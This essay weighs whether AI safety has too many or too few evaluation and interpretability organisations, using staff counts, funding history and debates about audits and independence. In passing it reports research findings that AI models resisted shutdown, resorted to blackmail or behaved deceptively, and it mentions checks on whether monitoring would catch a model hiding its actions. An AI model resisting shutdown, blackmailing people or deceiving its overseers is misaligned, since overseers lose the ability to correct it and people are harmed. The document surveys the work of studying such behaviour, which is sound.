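# Does AI safety have too many evaluation and interpretability organisations, or too few?

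## What these organisations do and how many there are

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or loss of human control. Since about 2022, a small industry has developed within the field to examine these systems. Some organisations test what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can do and how they behave. Others study the computations inside the models. People in the field disagree about whether there are too many of these organisations, too few, or roughly the right number working under bad conditions. Much of the disagreement depends on what the organisations do, who runs them and how to count them.

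### Evaluation, audit and interpretability

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The tester gives the model a set of questions or tasks, records what it produces and scores the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes several kinds. A capability evaluation measures performance on set tasks, such as graduate-level science questions. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards to find weak points. In an uplift study, they compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, only internet search. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings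 until the model performs as well as it can. A tester who skips this step may wrongly report that a model can't do something because the question was badly worded.

METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the stated conditions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It runs a model on a suite of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs for it, and works out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. It then reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought (the working that the model writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up the surrounding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under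 a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it handled the results, so another evaluator might have got a different number from the same model and tasks.

An audit checks a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, and evaluations can form part of the evidence. The auditor takes a claim, such as that the company's monitoring would catch a model that hid what it was doing, and asks for the internal records, test results and staff interviews needed to support it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception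 by the company. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

Full audits of frontier developers therefore hardly exist, but some current work comes close. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce, a non-profit lab in San Francisco, examine its own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend) for gaps. Transluce is checking the company's testing, and there is no settled standard yet for judging that testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments separately from METR's evaluations of models.

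Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model contains a very large number of simple units, called neurons, each of which takes on a numerical value, its activation, as the model processes text. Researchers look for the activations that go with a particular idea or behaviour, then alter them and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. In a comment on Transluce's launch announcement, a user of one of its tools described asking Llama, a language model from Meta, how many times the letter r occurs in "berry". Llama answered zero. The tool showed activity in clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" also stands for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. An evaluation would have recorded the wrong count, but with the interpretability tool the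 user could also find a possible cause and test it. One informal trial does not establish why models miscount letters in general.

Many organisations do more than one of these things. Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, announced in 2023 that it planned to work on interpretability, evaluations and auditing. Transluce builds systems that test how AI agents behave and others that interpret their inner workings. This overlap matters when someone counting the organisations has to put each one in a single category.

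### Who does the work

The same test can come from the developer, a contractor or an independent body. Developers routinely test their own models. OpenAI already had a Preparedness team writing safety tests when TIME reported on the field in March 2024. Such a team has the best access, but its employer also wants to release the model. A paid contractor brings outside skill, but the customer sets the brief. An independent body chooses its own methods, publishes its own conclusions and does not need the developer's money. A third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests a model and is neither its developer nor the developer's customer, so the term includes both contractors and independent bodies.

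The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI developers' industry body, says that outside testers can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that they can help protect against blind spots. Testers looking for blind spots need the freedom to choose what to test, but a narrow brief is enough if they are only confirming results.

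An evaluator's independence from AI companies is a matter of degree and can vary from job to job. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses which assessments were paid for, refuses payment that depends on the findings, and keeps control of the analysis and of its own public report. METR has taken no funding from AI companies but uses their models for free. Most of the model evaluations it lists were done in partnership with the developer. Its June 2025 report on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement, which is easier when a developer publishes the model for anyone to run.

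METR, Transluce and SecureBio are non-profits. Apollo Research no longer is, though older descriptions of the field still list it as one. It began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects without a legal form of their own. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. It thought a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations and research at scale. By then it had raised a first round of investment and was setting up a separate team to build monitoring tools for AI agents. It reserved one board seat, and a second if the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It still evaluates models for frontier developers.

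Governments also run institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nine countries and the European Union take part in the international network that produced the guide to automated evaluation. These bodies do more than test. UK AISI leads a fund of over £15 million for alignment research, which the department announced in a July 2025 press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public bodies and philanthropies back the fund.

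Among the companies, Goodfire specialises in interpretability. Under its agreement with OpenAI, its researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how useful models are for cyberattacks. Vals AI compares models on professional work such as law and finance. Some much larger firms do related work but don't consider themselves part of AI safety. Alice (2026), a security company that simulates attacks on models for Anthropic, Google and others, claims in its own funding announcement to have more than 150 researchers and nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The consulting firm Accenture has agreed to supply Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

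University groups make up much of the rest. David Bau at Northeastern University and Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lead interpretability groups, and Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois works on evaluation. Developers also have in-house teams, and Anthropic's interpretability team is among the largest anywhere. University groups are seldom separate legal entities, and teams inside developers never are, so neither would appear in a register of companies and charities.

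Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and set up ARC Evals on her own, within the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), because she thought a neutral outsider should be developing such tests. The organisation later described its early work with companies as a pilot of informal procedures. It had examined an early GPT-4, but said it would still need to test the final version, and be able to train it further, to judge the model reliably. Apollo and the UK institute followed in 2023. That December, ARC Evals left ARC and became METR, which had 20 employees by the following March. Transluce and Goodfire started in 2024, and governments formed their international network that November. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, then launched publicly in San Diego and released AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation and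 the disclosure of conflicts of interest. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI is a non-profit think tank that promotes auditing, and Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that, apart from some pilot projects, it does not plan to conduct audits itself. By the end of September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies had signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

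### Counting them

The best starting point is a public dataset from September 2025. It lists 68 active organisations in technical AI safety, with an estimated 620 full-time-equivalent staff, and another 45 in policy, governance and advocacy, with an estimated 489. Its compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. According to curves the compiler fitted for 2010 to 2025, the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

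Each organisation in the technical list has one label. Adding up the rows gives three evaluation organisations with a total of 100 FTEs: UK AISI with 50, METR with 31 and Apollo with 19. There are ten interpretability organisations with a total of 122 FTEs, and the largest are Anthropic with 40, Goodfire with 29 and Transluce with 15.

These totals are fragile, because one label per organisation forces some odd choices. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Anthropic also tests its models and works on other safety methods. Transluce counts as interpretability too. Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, appears under AI security with 6 FTEs, and US CAISI is in the non-technical list under governance with 10. A few reasonable changes alter the picture a good deal:

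| Where one draws the boundary | Evaluation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler's labels | 3 organisations, 100 FTEs | 10 organisations, 122 FTEs |
| Transluce under evaluation | 4 organisations, 115 FTEs | 9 organisations, 107 FTEs |
| The same, without Anthropic | 4 organisations, 115 FTEs | 8 organisations, 67 FTEs |
| The same, with Palisade Research and US CAISI under evaluation | 6 organisations, 131 FTEs | 8 organisations, 67 FTEs |

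By the compiler's labels, interpretability employs about a fifth more people than evaluation. In the last row, which leaves out Anthropic, evaluation employs nearly twice as many as interpretability. The difference comes entirely from how staff are counted. Anthropic does have a large interpretability team, so leaving it out altogether goes too far, and the true figure is probably somewhere between the rows. Including commercial security firms could outweigh these differences. If Alice's claim of 150 researchers is right and their work counts as evaluation, Alice alone has more people than the whole evaluation column.

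The list also has plain errors. Apart Research, which organises AI safety research sprints, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Three of the table's 70 rows give a year of closure, which leaves 67 active entries, or 66 if Apart is counted once. The compiler reported 68.

Readers of the dataset found larger gaps. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it has about 18 technical FTEs, while the dataset lists 10. The same researcher thought that the list omits many Chinese groups and a great deal of university research that is relevant to safety but not labelled as such. The list also overcounts in places. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of the 25 FTEs in its entry work on the governance of very advanced AI. The compiler accepted that the figures count staff at AI safety organisations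 rather than everyone who does safety work. Undercounting in universities probably matters most for interpretability, since academics can do much of that research on openly available models without a developer's permission.

In September 2026, Andrew Freedman estimated that there were a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI companies against safety criteria. His estimate is roughly ten times the three in the dataset. A year of growth at around 24% cannot explain the difference, so most of it must come from a wider definition of an evaluation organisation.

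The launch of the AI Evaluator Forum supports that reading. Transluce's announcement of the event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, AVERI, the research institute RAND and the University of Illinois, among others. Of those six, only METR has the evaluation label in the dataset. Transluce is under interpretability, and the other four are in neither list. Irregular and Vals AI are also missing. Adding the government institutes and commercial testers to the organisations involved in the forum would soon bring the count to Freedman's few dozen.

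Fewer still get to test unreleased frontier models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers: the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Its later agreements for deeper access cover four organisations, including METR and Apollo from the first list. Neither list is complete, because OpenAI presented them as examples or as a first stage, and SecureBio has also tested its models. Even so, a developer deals with perhaps half a dozen evaluators before a release, out of a few dozen in a field that can look crowded to a donor.

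### What "too many" can mean

A complaint that there are too many organisations is about how the field divides its people into separate bodies, each with its own management, fundraising and dealings with developers, so a merger would address it. Five of the ten interpretability organisations in the dataset have five FTEs or fewer, with 18 FTEs between them. Merging those five would reduce the number of organisations from ten to six and leave the number of people at 122. The complaint applies little to the compiler's evaluation category, where three organisations average 33 FTEs each, though it applies more to Freedman's few dozen.

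The claim that the field has too many people is different from the claim that it has too many organisations, and mergers would not address it. It means that some staff could leave without much harm to the useful work in evaluation or interpretability. There could be too many organisations and too few people, for instance if a thorough test needs a team of fifteen and the field has three teams of five.

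The remaining complaint is that evaluation and interpretability take up too large a share of the field. A critic may grant that every interpretability researcher does useful work and still want the next one to work on something else. By the compiler's labels, evaluation has 16% of technical FTEs and interpretability 20%. Doubling every part of the field would not answer the complaint, because these percentages would stay the same. The combined share of evaluation and interpretability also depends on what counts as the field. It is 36% of the technical staff in the dataset, but only 20% when the total includes policy, governance and advocacy organisations.

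## The case for more organisations

The best-known argument for more organisations is that existing ones cannot grow fast enough to employ the people who want to work on AI safety but cannot find a job in it. Marius Hobbhahn (2023) made this argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He runs Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. He had recently started it when he wrote the essay, and he acknowledged that this biased him. The essay is about AI safety organisations in general, and it mentions evaluation and interpretability mainly as examples of research areas where people can already learn from existing models.

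### Hobbhahn's argument from unused talent

Hobbhahn accepted that people should normally join an existing organisation, where they can find mentors and build a team. He thought AI safety was an exception because of the quality of the people it turned away. He estimated that the applicants to Apollo's newly opened hiring round could alone have staffed a handful of new organisations. He had the same impression of people rejected by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the non-profit Redwood Research, and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He considered a grant for independent research a poor substitute for joining an organisation, because people with families or established careers seldom accept the risk.

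He guessed that suitable people outnumbered places by between 2 and 20 to one. The lower figure counts only people who could do meaningful work within a month of starting, while the higher also includes those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He had no solid method for either figure and could not publish the hiring data behind his impressions. People also apply to several organisations at once, so the number of rejections across ten hiring rounds may be far higher than the number of people rejected.

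Hobbhahn then estimated how fast the field needs to grow. He supposed that making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo space programme, which employed 400,000. With 100 to 500 people working on the problem in 2023, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. If AI transforms the world around 2040, growing tenfold every five years would be enough. But Hobbhahn expected that transformation by 2033 or earlier, and he wanted the first hundredfold increase within three to five years so that people had time to build expertise, so he set a target of tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but probably not every two.

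This step is weaker than the evidence about applicants. Much of the labour on the Manhattan Project went into building and running factories, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many researchers AI safety needs. Hobbhahn's conclusion also depends on the limit he puts on existing organisations, and he gives no evidence for that limit. Someone who expects slower progress in AI, or thinks a few hundred good researchers are enough, can accept his claims about applicants and still see no need for new organisations.

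The field is well short of his target. Tenfold growth from a base of 100 to 500 people would have meant 1,000 to 5,000 by September 2025. The dataset from that month contains an estimated 620 technical staff, up from about 300 in the same compiler's estimate for 2022. At the compiler's fitted growth rate of 21% a year, a tenfold increase takes about twelve years. Founders did start new organisations during this period, such as Transluce and Goodfire. It is unclear from the staff totals whether a lack of organisations, money or mentors held the field back.

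Hobbhahn also argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations closed. Most of their staff, he said, could not otherwise have worked in the field, and some would have joined teams that make AI more capable. They could take the skills they had learned to another safety organisation. He considered Redwood Research, which expanded quickly and then shrank, mostly a success because it had trained many good researchers. He therefore wanted funders to offer a starter grant to groups of up to five people, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or at most $1.5 million per group.

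In response to the worry that start-ups would tie up people the leading developers need, Hobbhahn said that staff are free to leave and that developers can offer more money, computing power and mentoring. He did not address the demands on funders' time. In a comment on the essay, Ajeya Cotra said she was the only person at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She set a higher bar for new organisations because they often brought complications that academic grants did not, especially when the founders were young. Every start-up she assessed took time from other grants. Hobbhahn also offered no evidence on hiring or funding to show whether new organisations draw staff and money away from older ones.

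Critics had told Hobbhahn that the field was short of good research plans and people able to lead them, rather than organisations. He answered that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating other people's work, extending it or taking on projects that established organisations wanted to outsource. This answer is somewhat persuasive for evaluation, because repeating a test independently is a useful check. But if most new groups repeat published tests on publicly available models, they won't cover the risks that nobody tests now.

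Founders have started several new organisations since Hobbhahn wrote, which is part of what he asked for. Money was scarce in 2023 because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor, had collapsed. Hobbhahn suggested venture capital as an alternative for groups whose research could become a product, but warned that investors might not share a founder's aims. Apollo has since raised investment itself.

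The argument about founders has also continued since the conditions of 2023 changed. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS (2025) argued that the field gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to people who build organisations, and that this drives potential founders away. Kidd is a founder himself, and he declared this conflict of interest and admitted that he had less evidence than he would like. One commenter on the essay agreed that many more people should start organisations but found the arguments weak, and denied that the field needs founders in order to grow. The commenter also pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, which now build the most capable models. Hobbhahn had already considered the danger that new organisations would end up building such models. He thought that a group with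 less than about $50 million could not train a model near the frontier, and that funders could look for leaders with a record of caring about safety.

### Nine gaps in outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues compare how outsiders assessed frontier AI systems in January 2026 with how they might do so in a mature auditing regime, and find a gap in each of nine respects. The first three columns below summarise their comparison, and the last adds a judgement of how much having more organisations would help.

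| Respect | January 2026 | Mature regime | Effect of more organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports with justified redactions | Small |
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's, with a few deeper pilots | Comparable to a trusted internal engineer's | Small |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields | Moderate, if they add staff and computing power |
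| Standardisation | Emerging norms and bespoke contracts | Clear professional norms with incentives to follow them | Small, possibly negative |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | Monitoring that downgrades a finding when the system changes | Moderate |
| Scope | Mainly the capabilities of models | The whole company, including security and governance | Large, if they bring new expertise |
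| Scale | A few developers take part voluntarily | Every frontier developer takes part | Small now, large if audits become compulsory |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill | Access and income are secure whatever the findings | Uncertain |
| Ecosystem maturity | A few specialists and government agencies | Specialists, generalists and public bodies that coordinate | Large |

Access is the clearest case where adding organisations does not help. Developers decide what outsiders may see, and a second evaluator has no more power than the first to obtain training data or a model's internal computations. Access has improved in places since January, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only where the developer agreed to it. Developers could even become more selective if more evaluators ask for deeper access, because arranging it securely takes staff time.

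Reporting and standardisation depend on shared rules. Brundage and colleagues find that readers often cannot compare evaluators' results, because evaluators use different scoring methods and make different assumptions about who might misuse a model and how. Each new organisation may add another method unless it adopts a common standard such as AEF-1. Evaluation contracts are usually confidential and negotiated one at a time, and some developers do not name their testers. Evaluators could insist on better terms together, but a developer could then turn to an evaluator that had not joined them.

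Rigorous evaluation and monitoring both need people. Outside teams have a fraction of developers' staff, computing power and specialised tools, and they often work to very short deadlines. Extra people would help, whether they joined METR or a new organisation. Monitoring also requires someone to notice when a developer changes a system that an evaluator has already tested. Outsiders can do part of this without the developer's permission. The stampr-AI project, for example, checks the public interfaces of models for changes in their "fingerprints", the patterns that identify a particular version. New groups could expand such work without competing for a developer's attention.

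The case for new entrants is stronger for kinds of assessment that are rarely done. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety and security culture. They also found little testing of safeguards across a whole platform, such as whether a company would notice someone who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. An evaluator that specialises in measuring models may have nobody who knows how to investigate a company. Law firms, accountants and penetration testers (whom companies hire to break into their own systems) have that expertise. The field could therefore fill this gap by recruiting established firms from outside AI safety, without any start-ups.

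The immediate problem is developers' demand for outside evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Another ten evaluators would not oblige any of them to take part. The supply of evaluators matters more once developers are required to undergo outside assessment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, requires signatories to undergo external evaluation, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. A shortage of assessors could become a valid reason for skipping it. Brundage and colleagues thought existing organisations could probably cover every frontier developer at the lower levels of assurance with help from universities and large professional firms, but could not immediately do so at the highest.

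The most direct reason to create new organisations rather than enlarge existing ones is that existing ones may struggle to test Chinese systems. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Restrictions on moving data across borders, language differences and political rivalry could all prevent them from working with a Chinese developer. A competent Chinese evaluator would face fewer of these obstacles, while doubling METR's staff would not remove any of them.

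More organisations could make evaluators more or less independent, depending on who pays and chooses them. An evaluator with many clients depends less on each one, but a developer with many evaluators to choose from can look for a lenient one.

The entry on ecosystem maturity comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a small number of evaluators is a defect only if the work needs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They set no target, and say the right number of auditors depends on the number of clients and audits, the breadth and depth of the audits, and how many qualified people are available. Their case for growth is therefore strongest where they can name work that nobody does, as with safety culture and Chinese models.

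### Variety and resilience

Brundage and colleagues would prefer a broad pool of auditors even if a single very large evaluator had enough staff for all this work. They argue that a broad pool brings in more kinds of expertise, encourages innovation, allows different methods and avoids dependence on one organisation.

Audits need different kinds of expertise, because a team that is excellent at testing for biological risks may be mediocre at detecting deception. But specialists don't all need to deal separately with each developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, or that several organisations could form a consortium. Both arrangements carry the risk that each partner assumes another has checked something.

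Variety of method requires at least two evaluators working on the same question. If a second team tested GPT-5.6 Sol on different tasks and got a result similar to METR's, readers would have more reason to trust both. If the results differed, readers would at least know that the method mattered. Brundage and colleagues want a future oversight body to have separate auditors repeat some audits with the same access, and someone to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Neither check is possible with only one competent auditor. Evaluators that share tools, training and assumptions may miss the same flaws, which would make their agreement weak evidence of safety, so their differences need measuring.

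Having more evaluators adds resilience, because testing can continue if a developer withdraws one evaluator's access, a larger company buys it, or its funding ends. Suppose that each evaluator has a 10% chance of dropping out in a given year for reasons of its own, and that there is a 5% chance of something stopping all of them at once, such as a developer ending outside testing. The chance of having no evaluator left is then c + (1 − c)pⁿ, where c is the chance of the shared failure, p is the chance of a separate one and n is the number of evaluators. That comes to 14.5% with one evaluator, about 6% with two and about 5.1% with three.

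The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. A second evaluator removes most of the risk of separate failures, and after a third, little remains. Further organisations do not reduce the risk of the shared failure. In 2023, a commenter on Hobbhahn's essay thought that only two philanthropic funders could give large sums. Ten evaluators that all depended on those two would have offered much less protection than ten with independent funding. A new evaluator with a different source of income, a different jurisdiction or its own right of access would add more resilience than a copy of an existing one.

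An early version of this debate appears in *Would more model evals teams be good*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong. It began with the worry that lenient evaluators would win the most clients. One participant replied that a single evaluator was "not a stable equilibrium", because nobody could make everyone agree to a monopoly, and that competing teams would develop better methods. The participant wanted incentives that would make the competition useful. Several other evaluators soon appeared, as the participant had predicted. This supports having more than one evaluator, but it doesn't show that a few dozen are too few.

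Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a way to reward good testing. A sponsor would send an evaluator a series of models without saying which were real candidates for release and which had a planted flaw. An evaluator that passed the flawed models would lose credibility. With several evaluators, the sponsor could compare how many flaws each one found. The participant saw practical problems, including the expense of making flawed models, the danger of someone releasing one, and the likelihood that news of a real model would leak.

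The participants did not consider that a government could create a stable monopoly by law. Brundage and colleagues advise against relying mainly on governments, because public agencies struggle to pay for technical experts and to keep up with new models, and because a single institution would hold a lot of power over the industry. They would rather have governments set the rules and supervise private auditors.

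### Growing existing organisations instead

In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, Ben West guessed that most people who could found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn replied that this depends on how much they would get to manage, whether their research plans fit the organisation, and how fast the field has to grow. Given the pace of hiring in 2023, he doubted that anyone could build a team as quickly inside an existing organisation as in a new one.

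West replied that large and small companies usually grow at similar percentage rates, so large ones add more people. At 30% a year, an organisation of 50 people gains 15, while one of five gains one or two. Hobbhahn would need to show that AI safety differs from the norm. It might, because a larger organisation is harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of every other team in it. But another commenter observed that a new organisation often needs a long time to earn credibility, and that good work may have little effect if decision-makers have never heard of the people who did it.

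Hobbhahn's evidence about applicants supports creating more jobs, but not necessarily more organisations. METR, a university or a government institute could provide those jobs as well as a start-up could, if it had the money and the managers. Location is a partial exception, since one reader noted that many people live in countries with no AI safety organisation and cannot or do not want to move. The surplus of applicants also does not show that the new jobs should be in evaluation or interpretability rather than in other parts of AI safety where the applicants would be useful.

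The gaps in rigour and monitoring also call mainly for larger teams. Brundage and colleagues propose increasing the supply of auditors with few new organisations, by training academics to work on audits part-time, giving individuals formal credentials, and pairing large professional firms with AI specialists. They also want some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small evaluator might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

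Enlarging an existing evaluator cannot provide a second opinion, or a replacement if that evaluator fails. Both require more than one organisation that can test for the same danger. The field could have thirty evaluators and still have only one able to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. For that danger, a second competent biology team would be more useful than ten more groups that test models' coding ability.

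## The case for fewer organisations

People who think there are too many organisations give three reasons, each with a different remedy. If evaluation is a poor use of the field's effort, funders should stop paying for it. If evaluators repeat one another's work, they could merge or share their tests. If developers can play small evaluators off against each other, the evaluators need a way to act together.

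### Evaluation as a poor use of effort

Gabriel Alfour (2026) takes the most hostile view in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. He thinks evaluation should get no further investment, and that it may be right to stop it altogether. His main examples of evaluators are Apollo, METR and UK AISI. He recommends ControlAI, a group he advises, as a better use of donors' money. ControlAI warns lawmakers that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction, and wants them to ban its development.

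In its published account of how its work could reduce risk, Apollo assumes that regulations will require outside audits, and action when an evaluation finds something worrying. Alfour replies that no such regulation exists. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. He concludes that evaluation achieves little without binding rules, and that it takes people and money away from the effort to get such rules.

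Developers do sometimes hold a model back voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could write working hacking tools. But Anthropic alone decided who got early access. Scale AI, which sells training data and also tests models, complains about this in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026).

Alfour also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They assume that a company may continue its research until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. He thinks the company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about how likely this is. A good evaluation result would not provide that proof. UK AISI, for example, says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not declare any system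 safe.

Alfour's remaining objection is that evaluators are not independent. Developers decide whether an evaluator gets access, when, and on what confidentiality terms. Insiders told him they would lose access if they publicly criticised a developer. He also quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, declined to call METR's work so far meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements had left it without formal permission to alert anyone. In the meantime, he writes, evaluators "de facto help with [the developers'] PR". He adds that two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, and that senior people at METR and UK AISI used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

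The evidence about access is the strongest part of Alfour's case. His insiders are anonymous, but Barnes spoke on the record, and OpenAI still had to approve METR's published account of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence about careers is weaker. One commenter on the essay pointed out that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, because they need people who understand the industry, and thought critics should judge evaluators by their decisions. Another thought the shared background mattered because evaluators and developers belong to one social circle with similar beliefs, and wanted a competent evaluator from entirely outside it. Closing METR would not provide one, so someone would probably have to start a new organisation.

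Several commenters also disputed Alfour's account of how laws come about. Legislators who want to constrain AI companies need someone to enforce the law. If evaluators with working tests already exist, the law only has to require companies to cooperate with them. Legislators could instead create a regulator with broad powers and let it work out the technical details later, but one commenter thought this would take more political will and could produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

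Another commenter said that Alfour was wrong about regulation, and listed laws in the European Union, New York, Texas, California and South Korea. The EU's code of practice asks for external evaluation, which partly meets Apollo's assumption about audits. But the commenter did not identify any listed law that forces a company to act on a worrying result, so the list is a weaker answer to the need for such rules.

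The same commenter used the history of American drug regulation to defend gradual progress. Companies could once sell almost any drug they liked. After decades of smaller steps, a 1962 law made them prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The commenter attributed this change both to earlier regulation, which had laid the groundwork, and to public outcry over a drug disaster. The example gives some support to both sides. Evaluators may be laying the groundwork for a stricter law, but Alfour can reply that legislators will not pass it until the public is alarmed, and that his kind of campaigning is what alarms people.

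Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of law each side wants. A government that sets stricter rules for more dangerous models has to measure how dangerous they are. David Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even a bad evaluation gives some information if its readers understand what it tested, and that the usual alternative is to rely on vibes or let the industry regulate itself. This is a good reply to people who want graded rules but distrust the tests, but a weaker one to Alfour, who thinks the experts' warnings already justify a ban.

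Alfour does not reject all testing, however. He says that ControlAI cites Palisade Research's findings on models that resist shutdown and Anthropic's on models that resort to blackmail, both of which come from structured tests of how models behave. One sympathetic commenter thought that the money for METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade or somewhere similar. Following that advice would change which evaluators donors support, but might not reduce the number of evaluators.

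Other people have complained about evaluation's share of funding without wanting to end it. The forum post *What’s the deal with evals* describes funders as "particularly enchanted" with evaluations, but acknowledges a coherent reason for this: good measurements might persuade policymakers to take early warnings seriously. The staff figures don't suggest that evaluation has left advocacy short of people. If everyone at the three evaluation organisations in the September 2025 dataset moved to policy, governance and advocacy groups, those groups would grow by only about a fifth, and many of the new staff would be better at writing software than at lobbying. Alfour may answer that the policy groups are part of the problem. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he criticises most of them for worrying about respectability when most politicians have never heard of the danger.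 But those groups could change their message without any evaluation organisation closing.

Evidence that campaigning does more good than evaluation would be a reason to give the next grant to campaigners. To justify closing existing evaluators, Alfour needs to show that they do harm, for example by reassuring a government that would otherwise have acted, and he gives no such case. One commenter who shared his unease about evaluators' closeness to developers said the essay had not explained how this closeness makes regulation less likely. The opposing claim, that evaluators helped get existing laws passed, is no better supported, since the commenter who made it offered it only as an impression.

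### Four political risks

Some supporters of evaluation also think its present form is doing political damage. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht calls evaluations a cornerstone of AI safety policy. He sets aside their technical quality and describes four ways they could lose their usefulness to policymakers.

Leicht thinks shared funding is the risk that opponents can exploit most easily. The same donors fund many prominent evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation, so the campaigners appear to be lobbying for their sister organisations' income. A similar conflict arose over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, because Dan Hendrycks was involved both in drafting it and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it had arguably lost the bill a lot of support by then. He would like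 evaluators to become ordinary companies that are less attached to the cause, and he would like government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry to hire them and decide what they test.

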